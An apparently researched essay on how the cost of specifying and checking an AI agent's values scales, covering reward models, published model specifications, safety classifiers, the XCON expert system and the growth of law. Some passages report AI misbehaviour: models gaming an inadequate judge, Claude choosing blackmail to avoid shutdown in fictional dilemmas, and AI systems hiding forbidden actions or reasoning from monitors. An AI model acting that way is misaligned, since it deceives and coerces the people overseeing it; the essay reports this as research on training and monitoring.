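A check that is easy to run rarely covers everything people care about. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still leak its users' passwords. The limits of easy checks could put an agent with humane values at a disadvantage. A rival that pursues only money can train on its bank balance, while an agent that aims to make its customers better off needs a way to judge whether they are.

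*WorldPM* suggests that larger reward models are better at judging some kinds of answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written but off-topic ones, models of every size improved steadily with more data. On questions with a definite right answer, mainly the larger models improved. On tests of subjective preference, neither size nor data brought a clear gain. Part of the reason may be that the people and AI systems who set those tests favored long, elaborate answers, while the models became less influenced by style as they grew.

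Research proposals are harder to judge than forum answers, because nobody knows yet which ones will work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score AI-written proposals, discuss disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

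The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. The other models did no better than guessing, within the margin of error, although some, such as Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the most capable available.

More computation helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Baig and colleagues tested four other models the same way, and none improved in both versions of the test. Models made some errors because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs written for different questions.

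The test is small, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for each model, and the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. In the comments under *TASTE*, one reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Even so, the results count against the idea that good judgement comes with general capability. If it doesn't, an agent could become much better at research without becoming better at telling which research is worth doing.

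Over-optimisation may also affect some of the most capable models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wants. It seems to him very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one user's impression, but we would expect this behaviour from a capable policy trained against an inadequate judge.

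### How fast the judge has to grow

Published judges vary enormously in size relative to their policies.

| Experiment | Policy (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Judge size ÷ policy size |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 6 billion | 0.03 |
| Xie and colleagues, best result | 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.4 |
| Raychev and colleagues, best result | 8 billion | 4 billion | 0.5 |
| Raychev and colleagues, best judge for a mid-sized policy | 4 billion | 14 billion | 3.5 |
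| Haosen Wang, judge that was hardest to fool | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | about 15 |
| *Calibrated Decision Rewards* | 1.7 billion | 27 billion | 16 |

The last row is from an experiment on maths problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). The paper notes that much of the benefit may have come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. The ratio falls as policies get larger, but we can't calculate *a* from this table because researchers chose most of these sizes for convenience, and it is much easier to run a judge 16 times the size of the policy when the policy is tiny.

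The study by Raychev and colleagues is more useful because it varied the two sizes separately. For judges that answered immediately, doubling the policy's size went with a gain of about 176 points in its gold rating, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of about 136. (A lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons.) Suppose a developer can afford a fixed total number of parameters. If those gains stayed the same at every size, the best division would always give the judge

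136 / (176 + 136) ≈ 44%

of the total. The judge would have to grow in proportion to the policy, so *a* would be 1. However, this calculation extends a rough fit to 16 training runs far beyond the sizes tested, and Raychev and colleagues warn against using the fit to decide how to divide up computation.

Other results suggest that making the judge larger eventually helps little. *RANGER* (2026) trained an agent to search for information in networks of linked facts, using judges of three sizes. The agent did much better with a 24-billion-parameter judge than with an 8-billion-parameter one, but only slightly better with a 128-billion-parameter judge than with the 24-billion-parameter one. The smallest judge also gave the most generous scores. If a task needs a judge of a certain size and no larger, *a* is 0 once the judge reaches that size. But the agent could need a larger judge if it took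 on harder tasks.

The evidence therefore fits any exponent from 0 to 1 for the judge's size, and none of these experiments suggests that a judge must grow faster than its policy. Even with an exponent of 1, judging could become a small share of an agent's total computation if the agent needs the judge only during training. Suppose a judge the same size as the policy scores 10 million answers in training, and the policy then writes 10 billion answers for users. If scoring an answer takes about as much computation as writing one, judging accounts for about 0.1% of the total. An agent that used best-of-*n*, or that kept learning from everything it did, would have to keep running the judge, and judging's share would stay near one half.

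## What deployed language models spend on following their specifications

Companies that offer language models to the public also have to decide how much judging to do during training and how much during use. Some publish a behavioural specification, which states how their model should act. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, covers when to refuse a request, whose instructions take priority and how to discuss politics. A developer can apply such a document in four places.

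A developer can train a specification into the model's weights, using examples of good behaviour or text about the specification, until the model follows it without a reminder. This need not add computation to an answer, because the training doesn't change the size of the network.

A developer can put the rules in the prompt, before each conversation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes computation. Caching avoids most of this work by processing the rules once, storing the intermediate results and reusing them in every conversation that begins with the same text. The model still has to do some computation to refer back to the stored results as it writes each new token.

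Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning can be about their specifications. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), OpenAI taught its o-series models to reason over the Model Spec before answering. A token of reasoning takes about as much computation as a token of the answer.

Some computation goes to a separate model that checks the conversation and blocks anything that breaks the rules. Each check takes an extra run, but this model can be much smaller than the main one.

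### A short question and a long task

Suppose someone asks a model a 100-token question and it answers in 400 tokens, for a total of 500. Now suppose an agent based on the same model works on a programming task in 200 steps. If it reads 1,000 new tokens, such as part of a file, and writes 500 at each step, the whole task takes 300,000 tokens.

Suppose also that the rules take up 2,000 tokens in the prompt, and that the model writes 200 tokens whenever it reasons about them. The checking model is a tenth of the main model's size, so each token it reads counts as a tenth of a token read by the main model. Both models store what they have already read.

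| Where the rules apply | Extra tokens, short question | Value share | Extra tokens, long task | Value share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Prompt, without sharing between conversations | 2,000 | 80% | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| Reasoning before each answer or step | 200 | 29% | 40,000 | 12% |
| Checking model | 50 | 9% | 30,000 | 9% |

Processing the rules in the prompt takes most of the computation for the short question but very little of it for the long task, because the agent processes them once and reuses the result for all 200 steps. Caching would help with the short question too, since a thousand conversations sharing the stored rules would each account for two tokens of the initial processing.

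Reasoning and checking recur at every step, so their shares would be the same for a task of 20,000 steps. As tasks get longer, *a* is about 0 for the prompt and 1 for reasoning and checking. Reasoning about the rules only once, at the start, would reduce the reasoning share to 0.07%, but the agent might need to reason about them again later, for example to decide what to do with someone's medical records that it finds at step 150.

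The checking model could also need much more computation than the table shows. If it had to reread the whole history at every step, it would read about 30 million tokens during the task and use 91% of the computation, despite being a tenth of the main model's size. Its computation would grow with the square of the number of steps, so *a* would be 2.

A larger main model uses more computation for every token, so the prompt and the reasoning keep the same shares of the total unless the model uses fewer tokens for them. But if the main model became ten times as large and the checking model stayed the same size, checking would fall from 9% of the computation to about 1%.

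### What developers have reported

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for the computation they use on safety checks. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner model compares content with a detailed list of categories to decide how OpenAI's systems should respond. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computation in some launches, but it gives no average.

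Some of these checks run repeatedly while a system produces a single result. While OpenAI's systems generate images, or videos with Sora 2, Safety Reasoner evaluates the output step by step so that it can stop unsafe output in time. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that.

Anthropic protects Claude against misuse with constitutional classifiers. The first version raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That increase is about 19% of the total cost with classifiers, close to OpenAI's 16%, which is also a percentage of the total. The classifiers also raised the rate at which Claude refused harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the next version, both effects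 made the first version less practical to deploy.

The next version has two stages. A light classifier screens all conversations and sends only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more computation. Suppose the first adds 0.5% to the main model's computation and the second would add 25% if it read everything. If 5% of the traffic reaches the second stage, the total is 0.5% + 5% × 25%, or 1.75%. The total depends on how much of the traffic looks suspicious, and would be 13% if half of it did.

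*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the complete system refuses 0.05% of real traffic and needs a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation around it. The first version added 23.7% to computation, but we can't divide that by 40 to get the new overhead, because it judged answers without the surrounding conversation. If the single classifier added as much computation as the first version, the new overhead would be about 0.6%, and if it added twice as much, about 1.2%.

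Part of the saving comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity. A probe can calculate a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed to produce its answer. With 10,000 such numbers, this takes about 10,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 100 billion. The probe's share of the computation would shrink further in a larger model. Doubling both the number of layers and the width of each layer makes a model about eight times as large, but a probe on one layer has only twice as many numbers to read, so *a* is about a third.

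Probes fit the fourth view because they reuse what the model has already learned. But they work only if a weighted sum of the model's internal activity can distinguish acceptable requests from unacceptable ones.

A separate checker may not need to grow much either, at least for simple judgements. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares the F1 scores of models that classify content by reasoning from a written policy. A model's F1 score is high only if it catches most of the harmful content and raises few false alarms.

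| Model | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The 20-billion-parameter model did as well as the one six times its size, and about as well as GPT-5, a much more capable general model. For this kind of sorting, a developer could probably keep the same checker as the main model grows, and *a* would be close to 0. But recognising a toxic message is much easier than telling whether one step of a long task will eventually hurt someone.

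OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which can take a lot of time and computation to reason from the policy. Training such a classifier is a way of compiling values, but a developer who changes the policy may then have to label new examples, whereas a model that reasons from the policy needs only the new text.

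The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show how much the companies chose to use, which may be more or less than their models need. They cover only checks on particular kinds of misuse, not the rest of what the companies want from their models. Anthropic's fortyfold reduction came from a better classifier design, so it is weak evidence of how the share changes as the main model becomes more capable.

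### How the documents have grown

Anthropic's first public constitution for Claude listed 58 principles. Its 2026 replacement is an explanation that fills about 80 pages, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*. OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, and the document had grown to 63 pages by February 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*.

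| Document | Date of version | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | May 2023 | 1,200 words |
| Anthropic's constitution | January 2026 | 23,000 words |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | April 2025 | 28,000 words |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | October 2025 | 38,000 words |

The constitution became about 19 times as long in 32 months. The Model Spec grew by about a third in six months, but both of its word counts are estimates, and some of the difference may come from how people made them.

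The Model Spec gives some support to the third view, that new abilities require new rules. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified when a model may treat a tool's output as authoritative, a question that arises only for models that can use tools. But the same update covered users with delusions or mania, and users who might depend on the assistant instead of other people. Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. The additions for these groups of users have more to do with who uses ChatGPT, and for what, than with how capable it is.

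Guo and Wolfe (2026) say in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that OpenAI also changes the Model Spec as it finds new cases the document needs to cover. A model with more users would run into more of these cases even if its abilities stayed the same.

Some of the specification's length saves computation. OpenAI explains that a model could in theory work out many of its default behaviours from general principles, such as whether someone who asks for a program also wants an explanation of the code. OpenAI considers it impractical for a model to do this on the fly, and thinks it would make the model less predictable, so the specification gives the answers in advance.

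Anthropic's constitution grew for a different reason. The Future of Life Institute had criticised the 2023 list for leaving Claude to decide how to balance conflicting principles. The new version explains more but still relies heavily on Claude's judgement. In its study of Claude's values, Anthropic writes that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of conversations a day. The two companies have therefore chosen different mixes of rules and standards, a choice lawmakers also face.

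Greater capability can also make guidance unnecessary. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in August 2026 OpenAI removed outdated parts of the Model Spec that it had written for models that didn't reason before answering. This is a small piece of direct evidence for the fourth view, though the same update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

Neither document takes up much storage. The October 2025 Model Spec has about 240,000 characters, or 240 kilobytes, which is 0.000024% of the size of a one-terabyte model. A version a thousand times as long would be 0.024%. The text would add much more to a prompt, relative to the prompt's length, because 38,000 words come to about 50,000 tokens, a hundred times as many as the short question and its answer.

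The documents also only partly determine how these models behave. OpenAI notes that the public version of its specification may leave out some details, and refers to more detailed policies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification for the main models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Training also shaped those models' behaviour, so their goal specifications are not empty. A word count measures how much a company has published, which could grow quickly even if what the model has learned about good behaviour stayed the same size.

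### Following many instructions at once

A longer specification gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model follows each instruction correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will follow ten instructions at once about 90% of the time, but a hundred only about 37% of the time. To follow a hundred at once 90% of the time, it would have to follow each one correctly 99.9% of the time. To do the same with 500, it could get each one wrong only about once in 4,700 attempts.

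Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misreads a request may break several rules at once. Clifford and colleagues' results with lists of 30 principles suggest that instructions can also interfere with each other. A developer could have the model check its answer against one instruction at a time, but the computation would grow in proportion to the number of instructions.

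The number of instructions that apply to a particular request matters more than the number in the document, and is usually far smaller. Under OpenAI's procedure for finding the applicable instructions, the model first identifies every instruction that might be relevant, whether from the Model Spec, the developer or the user. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-authority instruction or that a later message at the same level replaces. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

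If two top-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. This limits how much it has to deliberate, but the user may not get the help they wanted.

A more capable agent could have more instructions to reconcile. A chatbot answering a question about cooking may need to consider only a few, while an agent that spends a week planning a wedding has to remember what the couple, their parents and the caterer have asked for, as well as the rules about spending other people's money. If the number of relevant instructions grows more slowly than the work, the share of the agent's computation used to follow them will still fall.

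### Training on reasons and training on cases

Building a specification into a model's weights saves the most computation per decision, but developers can't train the model on every situation it will meet. How much training the model needs depends on how well it generalizes what it learns to new situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where an AI system could protect itself or achieve its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude chose the seriously wrong action in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples.

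| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI system behaves well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI system advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

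The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison. The AI system made the right choice in both sets of examples, but in one set it more often explained its choice in terms of ethics and values. Adding these reasons worked much better than showing the right choice alone.

The advice examples are better evidence about whether a lesson generalises, because the model was trained to advise people facing dilemmas and then tested on dilemmas it faced itself and could act on. They achieved the same result as the test-like examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on the advice examples also did best overall in a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like examples did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

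Besides their use of reasons, the advice examples differed from the others in how they were prepared. Claude drafted each dilemma, revised it, wrote an answer and then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewrite, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, almost as high as with no training. Much of the benefit therefore came from the quality of the answers. This preparation took extra computation, but only once. Three million tokens is less than 0.01% of the 45 billion that Olmo3's developers used for post-training.

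Training on reasons may also make the model write more at each decision. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, the untrained model justified blackmail in two short paragraphs. After training on advice, it went through five options and gave several reasons for accepting its shutdown. Values stored in the weights can therefore add reasoning tokens, although a rare dilemma would add little to the average.

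The same researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of training on documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. Researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before its final training. Documents about badly behaved systems made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The kind of document made little difference on more realistic tests of conversation and agent work. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results don't directly contradict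 each other, but they show that training on documents isn't reliable in general.

Anthropic's later assessment was also less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had tested mainly small and mid-sized Claude models, and warned that they had no systematic evidence about how their methods would work at larger scales. Lindsey was giving a general judgement rather than reporting a new experiment, but was writing seven months later, when Anthropic had more capable models and more experience of how they fail.

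If lessons carry over only to similar situations, a developer needs new training examples for each new kind of work an agent takes on. Upkeep would then grow with the range of the agent's abilities, and *a* would be about 1 if that range grew as fast as the rest of its training. If an agent can apply the reasons it has learned to unfamiliar work, it would need fewer new examples and *a* would be lower. Kutasov and colleagues' advice examples show that agents can do this, but not how often they do.

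Developers also have to verify that the training worked, and this is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that considers its rules without writing out its reasoning uses fewer tokens, but people can no longer read that reasoning to check its judgement. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore put more work into examining models' internal activity and investigating incidents, including some in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. The published overhead figures don't include any of this work.

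## Whether rule books outgrow what they govern

The specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are only a few years old, too recent to show whether a written specification must keep growing as it covers a wider range of things. Law has a much longer record, and so do some expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as if-then rules.

### A program that configured computers

In the late 1970s, Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers from hundreds of options. Orders often left out something essential or combined parts that didn't work together, so specialists checked each order and worked out where every part should go. A typical system had about 90 parts. Digital had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for this job.

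John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a rule-based program for configuring computers, called R1, which Digital later renamed XCON. One of its rules, simplified, was: if the next part is a terminal connector, and a cabinet has enough free slots of the right kind, check whether there is also room for its panel. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes the project's first two years, and later reports from Digital continue the count of rules.

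| Date | Rules | Main change since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases, and descriptions of all 420 components |
| June 1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities and corrections |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital takes over maintenance |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covers every VAX-11 computer made in the US, and some other machines |
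| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules now change each year |

The prototype could already configure simple orders, so McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. The special cases turned out to need twice as many rules as the basic task. Specialists couldn't list these cases in advance, and remembered them only when they saw R1 make a mistake. R1 made 12 mistakes in a formal test on 50 orders, and people at Digital then expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon. But from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Wrong or missing rules caused roughly two fifths of these reports. The rest came from wrong component descriptions, errors in the input and misunderstandings by the staff.

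This is what the third view predicts, but the 1980 rewrite fits the fourth view. McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months on it, and the new program could do more with a third fewer rules. About 150 rules became unnecessary for technical reasons, such as a better programming language. Another 150 disappeared because the programmers removed repetition, replaced several narrow rules with a general one or found a simpler strategy. They could do this only because they now understood the task much better than when they started.

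The rule count then rose by 350 in six months. About 100 of the new rules filled gaps in what R1 already did, and the other 250 gave it new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets should stand in a customer's room.

Nearly all these rules are about which parts fit where, so they belong to XCON's world model, not its values. Its goal, a complete, working computer, hardly changed. But in July 1980 a factory manager complained that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which its designers had considered one of its main purposes. The factory preferred to build what it could and ask the customer about the rest. R1 therefore needed about 50 rules to configure such orders a second time without the affected parts. Another 100 or so let it follow special requirements from customers buying many nearly identical systems. So roughly 150 of the 350 new rules responded to what the factory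 or its customers wanted, although much of their content was still technical knowledge about how to provide it.

The number of rules also grew with the products they described. The R1 prototype had more than 2.5 rules per component and covered fewer than 100 components. In September 1979, R1 covered 420 components with about 1.8 rules for each. At that ratio, the 6,200 rules of 1987 would have covered about 3,500 components. Digital's PDP-11 computers used more than ten times as many components as the VAX-11, and in 1981 Digital began working on extending R1 to them. If XCON eventually covered that whole range, it had fewer than 1.5 rules per component, and *a* was below 1 for the rules relative to the components.

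R1's rules were harder to maintain than to store. It took less than one person-year to make R1 good enough for regular use. In 1980, Digital set up a group of 12 people to look after it. Besides the manager, three collected data on components, five maintained and extended the rules, and three worked on how other departments would use the program. Polit writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Staff at Polit's company had to learn an unfamiliar programming language before they could do this maintenance.

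By 1987, about 3,100 rules were changing each year, or 12 every working day. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON still performed well but was becoming harder to change, and that Digital had developed a new language for its successor. If half the rules change each year regardless of how many there are, upkeep grows in proportion to the number of rules, and faster if each change also gets harder. Digital's new products caused much of this work, so a company that sold the same computers every year would have had less to revise.

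The time R1 took to configure an order rose from 2.5 minutes to 4 in early 1980, while the number of rules fell, because the average order had more components. It reached 15 minutes after Digital added the second pass for incomplete orders and moved R1 to a slower computer. Tests suggested that a faster version of the underlying software would cut this to about 1.5 minutes with no rules removed.

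### Writing down common sense

XCON's rules worked because computer configuration is a narrow subject. In 1984, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense, from how liquids behave to why people buy presents. Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or nearly $7 per statement. Lenat expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn the rest by reading, which would have made each new fact much easier to add, but his team was still writing statements by hand decades later.

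Cyc is better evidence about world models than about values. Language models now learn from ordinary text much of the background knowledge that Cyc's developers wrote out by hand, so the effort Cyc took is a poor guide to how much work it would take to represent an AI agent's values today.

### The growth of federal law

Law is a closer comparison, because much of it states what people must or must not do. In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020) counted the words, structural units such as chapters and paragraphs, and cross-references between sections in the federal statutes of the United States and Germany for each year from 1994 to 2018. For the United States they used the US Code, the official collection of general and permanent federal laws, and for Germany they built a similar collection from a legal database.

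American statutes grew 51%, from 14.0 million words to 21.2 million, and German statutes grew 64%, from 4.5 million to 7.4 million. The US Code is now more than 500 times as long as OpenAI's Model Spec.

To find out which subjects had grown, Katz and colleagues grouped chapters that often referred to each other. In both countries, social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest. Tax, environmental protection and immigration also grew strongly, while German rules on war restitution shrank. Some of this growth came from governments taking on more responsibilities, which is like an agent acquiring new goals. The third view, however, is about the goals an agent already has.

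Federal law includes both statutes and regulations, the detailed rules that the executive branch writes under powers granted by statutes. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) measures the growth of both. From 1998 to 2019, American regulations grew by 92%, from 43.9 million words to 84.3 million, while statutes grew by 41%, so a count of American statutes alone misses most of the growth. In Germany, statutes grew by 54% and regulations by 39%.

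The next table compares these figures with economic growth after inflation, using rounded official statistics. The last column gives the elasticity, which is the exponent that relates the two. An elasticity of 0.7 means that when the economy grows by 1%, the law grows by about 0.7%.

| Body of law | Period | Growth in words | Growth of the economy | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 1994–2018 | 51% | about 80% | 0.7 |
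| German statutes | 1994–2018 | 64% | about 40% | 1.5 |
| US statutes and regulations | 1998–2019 | 79% | about 60% | 1.2 |
| German statutes and regulations | 1998–2019 | 47% | about 33% | 1.3 |

Measured against the economy and the population, rule books do outgrow what they govern. The law grew faster than the economy in three of the four rows. It also grew faster than the population, which increased by about a quarter in the United States and about 2% in Germany between 1994 and 2018.

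However, the value share compares an agent's values with everything it stores and computes. The nearest equivalent for a country is all the information it keeps and processes. That information grew enormously over a period that began before most people had used the web, so the law's share of it must have shrunk a great deal. *a* may therefore be above 1 if we compare the law with the economy and far below 1 if we compare it with information. The second comparison is closer to the question about agents.

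References between sections give a rough test of whether rules interact in pairs. If every new rule interacted with every existing one, doubling the text would quadruple the number of references, an exponent of 2. Counts by Coupette and colleagues give an exponent of about 1.0 for American statutes, 1.2 for German statutes and 1.5 for American regulations, where the number of references rose by 159%. Lawyers have to combine more provisions than before, but the growth in references is well short of quadrupling with each doubling of the text. New references also tend to point to sections that are already prominent, so the difficulty of navigating the law has grown more slowly than the number of references suggests.

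### Why larger states have longer laws

Mulligan and Shleifer's *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation* compares the length of statutes across 37 American states in the early 2000s, rather than over time. It measures length in kilobytes, with one kilobyte equal to roughly one page. "Thou shalt not kill" takes up about 20 bytes, while a typical state's laws take up tens of thousands of kilobytes.

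States with more people had more law, but the elasticity was only 0.31. A state with ten times the population of another had about twice as much law, or a fifth as much per person. The result hardly changed when Mulligan and Shleifer allowed for land area, income and the number of lawyers, although the elasticity was 0.46 among the larger states. Population density didn't seem to explain why larger states had more law. New York and Texas had similar populations and similar amounts of law, although New York was about six times as densely populated.

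Bailey, Broughel and McLaughlin (2020), in *Larger Polities Are More Regulated*, repeated the comparison with the regulations of 46 states. They counted restrictions, which are words and phrases such as "must" and "may not" that create an obligation or a ban. The elasticity was 0.33, or 0.22 after allowing for a long list of other differences between states. Doubling the population therefore goes with about 16% to 25% more restrictions. (The paper's figure of 22% to 33% treats the elasticities themselves as the increase from a doubling.)

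To explain the pattern, Mulligan and Shleifer proposed that each regulation has a fixed cost and a benefit that depends on how often people need it. If *N* is the population and *f* is the number of disputes of a certain kind per person, a state regulates that kind of dispute when

*N* × *f* × (*b* − *c*) > *F*,

where *b* is the benefit of having the regulation for each dispute, *c* is the cost of applying it, and *F* is the fixed cost of writing it and setting up an office to run it. Suppose *F* is $100,000 a year and each dispute brings a net benefit of $50. The regulation is worthwhile once there are 2,000 such disputes a year. If one person in a thousand has a dispute of this kind each year, a state needs 2 million people. For a dispute ten times as rare, it needs 20 million.

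As a state grows, it therefore adds rules for increasingly rare disputes, and each new rule requires a larger increase in population than the last. Mulligan and Shleifer show that if the frequencies of disputes follow the same pattern as the sizes of cities and firms, with a few kinds very common and most rare, the number of regulated kinds grows roughly with the square root of the population. In that case *a* is about 0.5. The number of disputes that no regulation covers grows at the same rate, so a state with 100 times the population would have about ten times as many rules and ten times as many disputes left to judgement.

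An agent that stores rules for situations it often meets could follow the same pattern. If it makes a hundred times as many decisions of the same kinds, it may need only ten times as many rules. It would still use some computation to look up a rule for each decision, so this argument applies only to storage and difficult judgements.

The low elasticity across states seems to conflict with the rapid growth of federal law over time. A likely explanation is that states in the same year have similar technology and kinds of business, so a larger state mainly has more of the same disputes. Over time, the country also gained new things to regulate, such as online banks and data brokers, which were far less common in 1998 than in 2019. The comparison between states is therefore better evidence about an agent that does more of the same work, and the history of federal law is better evidence about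 one that takes on new kinds of work.

Growth over time looks more moderate when measured in restrictions per person. Bailey and colleagues found that this ratio stayed fairly constant in American federal regulations, at about one restriction for every 310 people, and in Canadian ones, at about one for every 435. In Australia, restrictions per person rose by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018. A constant ratio means that restrictions grow in proportion to population, an elasticity of about 1. The word count of American regulations has grown faster than population, perhaps because much of the new text defines terms or describes procedures instead of adding restrictions.

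### What else law contains

A legal code also includes much that an agent wouldn't need in its goal specification. For example, a law on bank safety has to define capital, set out how to calculate it and name the office that receives the report. These details are domain knowledge, like most of XCON's rules.

Laws are also bargains between groups that want different things. The tax code may exempt small farms because a majority needed a few more votes. Mulligan and Shleifer therefore define a regulation's benefit by its political value, which can differ from its value to society. Bailey and colleagues add that people who lose from a regulation may find it harder to organise against it in a larger population, which could also explain why larger states have more law. An agent with a single owner wouldn't need clauses written to win over competing groups, but an agent that served a whole country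 might.

Some laws also remain in force after they stop being useful. In 2006, Germany passed eight laws to remove old provisions, and every measure of its federal law fell that year. By 2011, it had cut the number of substantial acts from more than 1,800 to about 1,550, roughly the same as in 1994. Yet the total number of words kept growing over the longer period, so most of the increase came from longer acts rather than more of them. Some of the text in those acts may still be obsolete, and an agent that could rewrite its specification as thoroughly as McDermott rewrote R1 might keep it shorter.

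Each of these differences makes the law a poor measure of how long a specification of values would have to be, and most of them make it too long. But one important difference makes it too short. The law leaves out most of what people value, because lawmakers rely on people to learn it elsewhere. No statute explains how to be a good friend, and judges and citizens fill the gaps with common sense, as they do with incomplete contracts.

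### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can avoid some of this growth by writing less and leaving more to judgement. In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this as a choice about when to work out what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers do the work in advance. With a standard, such as "don't drive at an excessive speed," drivers have to predict what a court would consider excessive, and the court decides afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less to apply.

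Suppose a town wants to prevent dangerous driving. A standard that requires drivers to go at a safe speed takes one hour to write, but each disputed case then takes two hours of argument about whether the speed was safe. Setting a limit for every street takes 500 hours of surveying, but each case then takes only six minutes.

| Number of cases | Total time with the standard | Total time with the rule |
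|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 hours | 510 hours |
| 263 | about 527 hours | about 526 hours |
| 10,000 | 20,001 hours | 1,500 hours |

The rule takes less time overall if there are at least 263 cases. More generally, the break-even number is the extra time needed to write the rule divided by the time it saves per case. If driving conditions change and the town has to repeat the survey, it needs another 263 cases to make up the time. This is a problem for a rule book like XCON's, where half the rules changed each year and a typical rule may have lasted only about two years.

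Courts can also turn a standard into a set of rules as they decide cases. Once a judge has ruled that 60 miles per hour is excessive on a certain road in the rain, later courts can follow that decision without repeating the argument. This resembles the algorithm that worked out the best action for each situation once and then saved it. Lawmakers don't have to predict which situations will come up, but the first person in each new situation has to act without a clear rule.

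Better judgement can make standards preferable to rules. If the town's court could apply the standard in 12 minutes instead of two hours, the survey would be worthwhile only after 4,990 cases. Similarly, an agent that became more efficient at judging what is fair or safe could need fewer written rules, even as it took on more kinds of work.

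## How people make moral decisions cheaper

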